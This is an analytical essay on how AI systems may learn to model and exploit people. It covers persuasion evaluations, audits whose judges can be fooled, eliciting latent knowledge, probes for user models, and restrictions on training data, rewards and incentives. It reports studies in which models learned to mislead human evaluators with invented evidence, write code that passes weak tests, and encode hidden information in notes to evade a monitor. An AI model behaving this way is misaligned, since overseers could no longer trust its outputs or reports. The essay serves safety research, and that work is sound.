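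When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in 2023, persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures depends on deciding what a model knows about people. But without a persuasion threshold, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

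If Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the thresholds in its framework, Google treats the risk as acceptable, reasoning that the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. To guard against mistakes, Google sets alert thresholds to give early warning, tries to give models suitable tools and computing power during tests, and monitors them after release. It also checks later versions for important changes, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Size alone would be a poor guide to such changes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o, which they took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because of their later training. That is more than the 3.2 points they would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

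### When a low score is reassuring

An outcome test doesn't require deciding whether a system has knowledge of people, as long as the system is used under the conditions the test covers. The engineers Ben and Rita can both accept that people who discussed investments with Gemini 3 Pro changed their minds more often than people who read the cards. A company that plans to use the same system in the same way with similar customers can choose its safeguards from the measured effect. A threshold based on knowledge would also cover far too many systems, because any good tutoring or customer-service system has to predict how people will react, and most of them don't exploit anyone.

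An evaluator who applies a result to conditions she hasn't tested, or reads a low score as proof of safety, needs to explain why the score was low. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro only on health, it might have concluded that the model was fairly weak at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have held the model back on medical topics, and that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the model to be weak at manipulating people about investments.

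Refusals make a model's capabilities particularly hard to measure. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly changes how often it tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model attempts to manipulate people in 5 of 100 conversations and succeeds in 4. Its overall score is 4%, but it succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Five attempts are too few to establish much, so the evaluator should elicit more by changing the instructions or briefly retraining a copy of the model. She should then report how often the model tried and, separately, how often its attempts succeeded.

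The same low score can justify different decisions, depending on how hard the evaluator worked to get a high one. Suppose the subscription company blocks countdowns during a trial and sees no new exploit. It started with a probability of 0.3 that it had the general-model policy, and the fixed-trick policy would always pass this trial. If a general-model policy would also pass half the time, perhaps because the company gave it only a few wordings to choose from, the probability that the company has one is now

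(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

If the company offers a wide range of wordings, so that only one general-model policy in ten would pass, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.04. As before, blocking countdowns carries a loss of 1, plus 20 if the policy can find new exploits, and a broad restriction carries a loss of 4. Blocking has an expected loss of about 4.5 after the weak trial, so the company should choose the restriction. The expected loss is about 1.8 after the thorough trial, so blocking is enough.

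Sometimes a score is low because of the people or the setting. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim. This is good evidence that the interface helps, and obtaining it didn't require deciding what the model knew. But an evaluator who tested the model only with these warnings would badly underestimate what it could do without them. The warnings might also protect people less from a model that could switch to tactics the interface didn't catch. An evaluator can test for this by showing the model which tactics the interface catches and letting it look for others.

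An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a sales system singles out susceptible customers, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with simulated users, and raises acceptance by 60 percentage points among 2% of customers while changing nothing for the rest. The average rises by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. In a trial with 500 people in each group, where 20% accept the plain offer, chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 2.5 points, so the trial would not reveal the harm. The company would need roughly 20,000 people in each group for the 1.2-point effect to be three times the typical chance variation. Akbulut and colleagues' studies averaged about 370 people in each condition.

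A smaller trial could find the problem if the evaluator recruited enough people from the vulnerable group, but she has to guess which group that is. She might try people who are lonely, in debt or short of sleep. To draw up the list, she has to ask what the system could have learned about people, which is the question the outcome test seemed to avoid. She doesn't need to settle whether it knows any of this. Including a group the system can't recognise wastes some of the trial, but leaving out one it can recognise could mean missing the harm altogether.

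Knowledge tests can help the evaluator here, and she can also use them to anticipate what other people might build. In the rock, paper, scissors experiment, Llama-2 70B played almost at random, but a few lines of code that read its predictions and played the winning move would have cut its regret from 0.971 to 0.048 per round. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with human opinions by having a separate model choose the replies. A model that persuades nobody could therefore become dangerous when someone adds a small program, without any change to the model itself. If a model predicts people's reactions well but does badly in an outcome test, the evaluator should connect it to a program that chooses messages based on its predictions and rerun the test.

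## Audits: whether the auditor's judgement is independent of the system

An evaluator can measure how a system affects other people, but an auditor reads the system's output herself and decides whether to approve it, so the system may have learned to exploit her too. If it has, the developer can learn less from her approval than it seems.

### The transit-design argument

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers think they have made the system safe but aren't certain. They run it in isolation, first on data about an invented city and then on more outlandish data. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking design, with metrics and arguments to support it. They must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

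The auditors want a network that serves the city well, but they can't measure that in advance, so they have to use their own judgement and approve what looks good to them with limited time and information. A bad design can look good, and may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with a human model can tailor its designs to the auditors as well as to the city. They conclude that approval is weaker evidence of a good design when the system models people.

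They compare the audit to an exam, and the system's model of people to past exam papers. A student's mark reflects how well she knows the material if that is what she studied. If she studied past papers instead, her mark reflects how good she is at passing exams, and a higher mark may have even less to do with the material.

Leaving out human models wouldn't make the audit completely independent. Whenever the auditors reject a design, engineers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose faults the auditors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They worry more about in-loop optimisation, in which the system's own training or search favours whatever people will approve, because that pressure is stronger and operates far more often. (A developer might reduce it by giving feedback on the process instead of the result.)

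### What an approval is worth

With some invented figures, we can see how much an audit could lose. Let 30 of every 100 designs be good, and let the auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 27 good designs and 7 bad ones, so an approved design is good with probability 27/34, or 0.79. If training against the auditors raises the share of bad designs they approve to 70%, they approve 49 bad designs along with the 27 good ones. The probability falls to 27/76, or 0.36, which is hardly better than the 0.30 they could have assumed without an audit. Writing f for the share of bad designs that the auditors approve,

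P(good, given approved) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7f).

The formula has no term for what the system knows about the auditors. Training might raise f by producing a fixed trick, such as attaching a table of very precise passenger forecasts to every design, because designs with such tables tended to win approval. Or it might produce a system that works out which errors each auditor will miss. In either case, if f is 70%, an approval is worth 0.36. A system could also have a detailed model of people but use it only to predict where passengers will want to travel, and f might then stay at 10%.

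Outer-loop optimisation can do harm even if f stays the same. If the engineers request a new design after each rejection, an approved design is good with probability 0.79, however many attempts it took. But a single attempt leads to an approved bad design 7% of the time, whereas engineers who continue until a design passes end up with a bad one 21% of the time. The harm is greater if they repair only the faults that the auditors noticed, because the remaining bad designs are then the ones that look good, and f rises.

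### Measuring independence in bits

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence as higher mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose the auditors have one of two equally likely weaknesses, being too impressed by precise figures or being too impressed by attractive maps. In 90% of training runs, the policy learns to exploit the weakness the auditors actually have, and in the rest it learns to exploit the other one.

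Before seeing the policy, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the weakness. Afterwards she can guess it correctly 90% of the time, and her remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The policy therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the auditors. The amount is the same whether the policy has stored the rule "add precise figures" or represents the auditors' trust in figures and plans around it.

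A designer who uses this measure has to specify a range of ways the auditors might have been. If precise figures impress every auditor in that range, there is no uncertainty for the policy to reduce, so the policy carries zero bits about the weakness, even if it gets every bad design approved by adding figures. This is the earlier problem about facts that never vary, and it also affects facts that are very likely. If the observer is already 99% sure that the auditors' weakness is for precise figures, no policy can carry more than about 0.08 bits about it. The measure is therefore least sensitive to the weaknesses that nearly all auditors share, which are probably the easiest for training to find.

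Some information about auditors is also harmless. A system may have one bit of information about them, such as which of two languages they read, without getting any bad designs approved.

A more useful measure is how much the auditors' verdict reveals about whether a design is good. In the example, the verdict gives 0.46 bits of information about quality when f is 10% and only 0.04 bits when f is 70%. To estimate f, the developer can give specialists much more time with a sample of the system's designs and calculate what share of the bad ones the ordinary auditors approved. The sample has to come from the system because bad designs from elsewhere wouldn't contain whatever the system has learned to add.

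What the system knows about people matters more when the auditors change their procedure. Suppose they learn about the passenger tables and stop reading them. If the system has only that trick, f falls back to 10%. If it has a model of the auditors and can tell the procedure has changed, it may find something else that impresses them and keep f at 70%. A developer who gives the second possibility a probability of 0.3 should expect f to be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. An approval under the new procedure is then worth 0.58, compared with 0.79 if she were sure the system had only the one trick.

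### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured f with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model to score well on a reward model that predicts people's ratings. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct and paid the judges more for correct verdicts.

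| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but afterwards they defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes, so lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

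In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it never trained on human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because students in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote tangled programs that were wrong but could pass every test a student tried. It had learned to pass a check with the same weakness as the students' tests, so it could fool the students with no information about them except what the researchers had put into the reward.

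Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the reading task, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the texts off very early, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the text, so it could not check whether an answer was right and could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

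They then gave the full text to both the reward model and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task they found a milder version of the fault, which cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

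A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that the study withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Real audits can be like that. But a developer who reads the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF should now give it much less weight, at least for the reading task. It remains good evidence that when a reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training on it can make people worse at telling them apart.

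The repaired experiment also shows that training on approval can improve the work. In the transit example, suppose training raised the share of good designs from 30% to 72% and f from 10% to 70%. An approved design would then be good with probability 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.196) ≈ 0.77, almost the same as before training. The auditors would catch a much smaller share of the bad designs, but there would be fewer bad designs to catch.

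*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar mixture of effects in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of an AI assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, all four tracked kinds of misleading language became much more frequent. In a political neutrality test, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures, like the counts of manipulative cues in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, can't replace an estimate of f.

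### Looking inside for a model of the user

An auditor who doesn't trust her own reaction to a system's output can examine its internal activations. If she looks there for a model of herself, it matters whether the system meets the representational criterion. Researchers have mostly looked for models of ordinary users, using probes, which are simple classifiers for predicting some property of the user from a network's activations.

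Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. They had language models play users of a particular age, gender, level of education or social class. After each conversation, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes to predict the attribute from the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time. When 19 people used the chatbot, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns.

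Chen and colleagues also used a second set of probes to change the activations. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers moved its activations towards "low socioeconomic status", its answer was that there were no direct flights. For each attribute, they generated two answers to each of 30 questions, pushing the activations in opposite directions. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kinds of user at least 93% of the time.

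Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the high reading accuracies prove little. A classifier that sees only short sequences of words and letters in the conversations, and no activations, predicts the same attributes with an accuracy of 92% to 98%. The role-players had made the attributes obvious in what they wrote. Garg calls the score that a simple description of the input can achieve the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. A probe's result is then

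(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For gender, the probe scored 0.94, which covers only about a quarter of the small gap between the floor of 0.92 and the ceiling of 1. For education, it scored slightly below the floor. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. The floor quantifies Li and colleagues' condition that no equally simple function of the input should do the same job. But the wording of a conversation can't explain why the direct flights disappeared, because the question to the chatbot hadn't changed. The experiments that altered the activations are therefore better evidence of a user model than the probe's readings.

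Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, relied mainly on conversations that nobody had written to reveal a particular attribute. They took about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots, added some 31,000 prompts designed to get round safety training, and asked each of three language models multiple-choice questions about the user. Then they trained two linear maps. One map, A, compresses the activations h₁ of a model that has read the conversation into 128 numbers. The other, B, adds those numbers to the activations h₂ of a second copy that hasn't read it:

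h₂′ = h₂ + BAh₁.

Training adjusted only A and B until the second copy answered the questions about the user the way the first copy did. The 128 numbers must therefore contain much of what the model has inferred about the user, in a form the model can use.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing these numbers changed the model's answers about the user as intended 78% of the time, compared with 21% for editing the activations directly with the same strength and 13% for random edits. The edits weren't very precise, since an edit to one attribute changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average. But some edits affected more than the multiple-choice answers: when Holmov and colleagues edited the model's estimate of the user's intent, this changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

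One attribute studied was how much the user trusts AI, which is relevant to audits. An auditor could raise and lower a transit-planning system's estimate of her trust and see whether it recommends a different design or defends the same design differently. If it does, its output depends on its estimate of the auditor. A restriction on human models might treat this system the same as one that models only passengers, but the auditor has reason to trust its reports less.

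### Asking the system what it believes

If the auditor asks the system whether its design is any good, the system may not answer honestly, even though it may have better information than the auditor about some things, such as whether the trains will be overcrowded in ten years. The problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the questioner can't observe, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

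On one definition, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can give an honest decision that isn't truthful. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches her own best guess. This risks producing an evaluation simulator, which answers with whatever the evaluator would believe.

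Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about one yes-or-no question in ten. If her mistakes are random, a system that always gives the right answer earns a reward 90% of the time, and no other strategy can do better. But if she is wrong only about stations with wide platforms, because she assumes that they never get crowded, a system that tells her what she expects earns a reward every time, while a truthful one still earns it 90% of the time.

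The main result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. It compares a system whose goal is to give the true answer (the honest system) with one whose goal is to give the answer the evaluator believes (the simulator). Because the evaluator is always right in training, both systems give the same answers there and earn full reward. They behave differently only in situations where the evaluator would be wrong. If nothing else in the training method favors the honest system, training may produce the simulator.

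The theorem shows what may happen but doesn't give a probability. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well in training. Real methods usually do favour some, though nobody can yet be sure that they favour honest ones. The result also covers only methods whose feedback depends on behaviour, so it might not apply if a developer could reward a system for what its activations represent. Friedl and colleagues name this as a direction for future work but don't offer a solution.

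They also assume that the system and the evaluator represent the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what an honest answer to her question would be. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the system's answer can't affect the evaluator's opinion. It therefore doesn't cover a system that persuades her of something false, as Wen and colleagues' models did with their readers, and in that respect it understates the danger.

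An evaluation simulator can work without a human model. In the platform example, a system could earn full reward by storing the rule "if the platforms are wide, say that they won't be crowded". It could also represent the evaluator's assumption and work out what she will conclude from it. But an auditor who wants the answer to be honest as well as true has to ascribe beliefs about the trains to the system, because honesty depends on what the system believes. Friedl and colleagues represent such beliefs as a causal model and take no position on whether the system has a mind. The auditor can do the same without ascribing to the system any knowledge about her.

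### When a probe finds nothing

If the transit system's auditors search its activations for a model of themselves and their probes do no better than the floor, they may have looked for the wrong property. In Garg's tests on a network trained on Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, below a floor of 80% that Garg got by recording who had placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour. A probe for whether each square was "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, was right 99% of the time. Similarly, auditors who probe for "gullible auditor" might find nothing in a system that represents "will check the figures".

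Probes can also fail because they learned from the wrong examples. Holmov and colleagues trained some on prompts in which users stated their attributes. With Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with a probe for detecting misleading programs. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

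A low probe score may also be due to the test data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several invented studies, which required them to infer a hidden quantity. When Garg changed the data, a probe's score for a statistic that depended on this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still covered about 80% of the gap between the floor and the best possible score, so its lower score is not good evidence that the networks had stopped representing the statistic. An auditor who tests a system on conversations that reveal little about her should therefore expect a low score, even if the system forms a detailed picture of her when conversations reveal more.

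A negative result is more reassuring if the probe reliably detects models of the auditors. Suppose, as before, that the probability that the system has such a model is 0.3, and that the probe raises a false alarm for 10% of systems without one. If the probe detects 80% of such models, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) ≈ 0.09. If it detects only 40%, the probability is still 0.22. Developers can estimate the detection rate by deliberately training systems to model their auditors, but Wen and colleagues' result suggests that testing a probe on such systems could make it look far better than it is.

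A negative result helps the developer predict what would happen if the auditors stopped reading the passenger tables. An approval under that new procedure would be worth about 0.72 if the better probe found nothing and 0.62 if the weaker one found nothing, up from 0.58. But while the auditors keep reading the tables, an approval is worth only 0.36, even if the developer is certain that the system has no model of the auditors.

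## Design restrictions on data, feedback and models of people

A developer who worries about what a system has learned about its auditors, or about anyone else, could try to build it without models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant give another reason for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Bugs and confusion may make the first very advanced system slightly different from the one its builders intended, so the builders should want every similar design to be safe too. A bug in a system with detailed models of people could harm people more than the same bug in a system that models only proteins. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it is worth doing only if it is done very well.

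"Don't model people" is too vague for an engineer to follow. At the subscription company, it could mean keeping data about people out of training, no longer using people's responses as the reward, removing any model of people from the policy, or changing the objective so that the policy gains nothing by influencing people. These restrictions would affect the fixed-trick and general-model policies differently.

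| Ban on | How the company enforces it | Does it stop the fixed-trick policy? | Does it stop the general-model policy? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data about people | Filter the training data | No, if acceptances still count as reward | It may only delay it, if acceptances still count | Most human writing |
| Human responses as reward | Inspect the training set-up | Yes, but a system could copy the trick from human writing | Yes, but a system could learn about people from human writing | Learning what people find useful |
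| Internal human models | Search the policy's activations | No | Yes, if the search finds the model | Oversight of reasoning, and some protections |
| Incentives to influence people | Change the objective and retrain | Yes, if the objective covers the right weakness | Yes, on the same condition | Lost performance, and a model of people to calculate the reward |

### Training without data about people

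Some developers already filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models. The evidence on how well this works comes from subjects such as biology, medicine and chess rather than from knowledge of people.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen". This was about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to put some of these documents back in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models performed at chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000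 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and passages from training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. But someone with the right data can cheaply reverse the effect of a filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for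 about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data, since the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. A company that trains on its customers' responses doesn't face this obstacle, because every offer it sends produces more data and it needs very little. If the subscription policy sends 20 late-night countdowns and 20 plain offers, it can expect about 16 acceptances for the countdowns and 4 for the plain offers. Chance typically moves that difference of 12 by only about 2.5, so 40 offers are usually enough for the policy to learn that the countdowns work better. The policy never had any psychology books to learn from, so filtering them out wouldn't stop it.

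A general model of people would take longer to learn, but the rest of the training data may supply much of it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games in which no king was ever in check. When first shown a check, the models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on checks. In another experiment, the models could read replies to check but got no training signal for predicting them. Once the signal was restored, they learned to escape check with less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps. An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the models must already have learned part of the real skill from ordinary moves. Restoring a withheld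 skill also took less training as the models improved.

If persuasion is like this, a capable language model that has never read about selling could learn to exploit people from fairly few responses. Developers could make relearning harder by training a model to predict the unwanted text badly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that relearning medical knowledge after such training took over 20 times as much data as after filtering alone. But a model trained to predict text about people badly would probably be of little use for talking to them.

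Filtering out knowledge of people would also mean removing much more text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. A model could learn from novels, emails and complaints about salesmen that tired people give in more easily. A filter that removed every document from which a model could learn something about people would leave very little human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in computer-generated worlds instead, which may suit a system that designs proteins but not one that answers customers.

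Even a successful filter doesn't stop a system from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. A sales chatbot can read a customer's messages, and anyone can give it a manual on persuasion.

### Training without human responses as reward

The company can check whether it rewards human responses by reading its own code and records, without looking inside the policy. If it stops rewarding acceptances, its training no longer favours countdowns, and therefore no longer favours either subscription policy.

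The ban also has to cover indirect responses. Revenue is a record of what customers did, and a reward model's scores depend on people's ratings. Simulated responses count too, since the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study learned to manipulate people by training only on simulated users. Even a reward without ratings can have the same weakness as human judges, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

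A company might prefer to keep the responses and add some safety training. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training on user feedback, the harmful behaviour decreased little, but the models scored better on safety evaluations. A developer who relied on those scores would have become more confident that the models were safe, with little reason.

A system can also learn to influence people by imitation, without any reward from them. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text can pick up manipulative behaviour from the people who wrote it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) trained a fairly small language model to reproduce persuasive arguments, which increased its effect on people's attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a model trained on harmless persuasive text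 began trying to persuade people on other subjects without being asked. Its score for such attempts on conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%, though this measures how often it tried, not whether it convinced anyone. A language model could therefore copy countdowns from old marketing emails even if nobody rewarded it for sales.

The ban is most limiting where people's responses are the only good measure of success. Developers can use a proof checker to reward a system for correct proofs, but no program can check whether an explanation has helped someone. Without acceptances, the subscription company can't learn which wording its customers find clear. It could write an explicit objective instead, but Kumar and Garrabrant warn that such objectives usually leave out things people care about.

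### Forbidding an internal human model

By 2021, when he debated Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant worried mainly that an overseer would find it hard to tell modelling people from manipulating them.

Suppose engineers can partly see what a system is reasoning about. If they let it model people but forbid manipulation, they have to tell whether it is working out what a passenger would like or what an auditor would overlook. Both involve predicting people, and Garrabrant saw no hope of telling them apart in a very capable system. If the engineers forbid all reasoning about people, they only have to distinguish it from reasoning about subjects such as physics. Garrabrant thought this might be possible after 20 years of serious work.

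Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight. Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs to know little about people even if they help train it, while one that sells things needs to know a lot about them wherever its feedback comes from. Shah was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever one thinks of a ban.

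In the conversation, they came to agree that feedback on a system's reasoning carries more information about people than feedback on its results. A measurement can show whether a predicted protein shape is right without revealing much about the person who took it, but someone who judges each step of the reasoning reveals which arguments she finds convincing. Shah guessed, with made-up numbers, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people tenfold in a physics system but add only 1% in a sales system, because the sales system would already have so much.

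A strict ban would therefore stop developers from supervising how a system reasons. The system would have to discover its own way of reasoning through something like evolution, and people might not understand the result. Developers would be trading one risk for another, and Garrabrant wasn't sure which was greater. Shah added that a science system only somewhat more capable than people might be safe because it knew too little about them to trick them, but a far more capable one could quickly learn about them if that became useful. Neither thought a plan without human models was likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more people to study it because so few did, while Shah thought the effort would be better spent on oversight.

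Garrabrant's argument requires a human model that engineers can detect. Engineers could correctly report that the fixed-trick policy does no reasoning about people, even though 80% of customers would still accept the countdown. A test for any information about people would catch more, but it would also catch a train timetable, which reflects when people travel. An audience member objected that mutual information was too low a bar for this reason. Garrabrant agreed that it wasn't the right measure, though a better one might resemble it.

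The ban might turn a general-model policy into a fixed-trick one. If engineers remove the policy's estimate of customers' tiredness but keep rewarding acceptances, training still favours late-night countdowns, and the policy can learn to send them based only on the time. Customers would then get the same messages. The company would still benefit, because once it had stopped training and blocked countdowns, the policy would have no model from which to derive a new exploit.

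Engineers could also fail to remove a network's model of people. Garrabrant mentioned a technique for making credit scores fairer, in which developers check whether they can predict an applicant's race from a network's last layer and then train the network until they can't. One could try the same with models of people, but the network might learn to hide the information. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in a simulated loan office. A monitor checked a language model's notes for references to applicants' nationality, which was useful for predicting whether a loan would do well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the language model to encode nationality in its notes in a way the monitor didn't catch. Such encoding is easier to check for in written text, as in this experiment, than in a network's activations.

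### Removing the incentive to influence people

Instead of searching for a human model, a designer can ask whether the policy gains anything by influencing people. Carroll and colleagues describe how to analyse this with a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive over something, X, if the diagram contains a path

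decision → X → reward.

At the subscription company, the message affects the customer's answer, and the answer determines the reward. The policy therefore has an incentive to control the answer, as the company intended. To ban only exploitation, a designer has to specify which parts of a person the policy may not use to get the answer.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these parts delicate. A delicate state, such as someone's political beliefs, is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Their method gives the system no credit for changing it. If a is an action and Z(a) is the delicate state that follows, ordinary training scores the action by the reward R(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective instead uses

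R(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action. The system gets the reward it would have earned if the delicate state had developed as it does after the default.

In the paper's first example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. The path-specific agent has the person's position as its delicate state, so its reward is calculated as if he were still standing there. It gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

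For the subscription policy, let the delicate state be how hurried the customer feels. Suppose a plain offer sent late at night gets 50% acceptance, and adding a countdown raises this to 80% only by making people feel hurried. Under a path-specific objective with the plain offer as the default, both messages score 50%, so training doesn't favor the countdown. The restriction applies to both policies because it changes what training rewards, regardless of what is inside them. If the company has already deployed the fixed-trick policy, the new objective has no effect until the company retrains that policy.

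The policy would still send its plain offers late at night, when they get 50% instead of 20%. Its offers don't make anyone tired, so it has no incentive to control how tired people are at midnight, and it only chooses a time when they are already tired. The designer could instead define the delicate state as how tired a customer is when she reads the offer, which the policy does control by choosing the hour. If the default were a daytime offer, the late-night one would lose its advantage. Both diagrams describe the same policy and the same customers. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how to draw such a diagram, and here the choice of diagram determines whether the policy may exploit tiredness.

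The designer also has to estimate how people would have responded if they hadn't felt hurried, which sales records don't show directly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its starting value. They note that experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step, though a simulation can calculate them. The company may therefore need a good model of people in its training process to remove the policy's incentive to exploit them, and a ban on data about people would make that model much harder to build.

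In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommended articles to ten types of user. The delicate state was the users' preferences, which shifted toward whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop this drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes people safe only if unrewarded influence is unlikely to harm them. The researchers call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentive more broadly, so that a system can have an incentive to influence people even if the influence is a side effect rather than a means to its reward.

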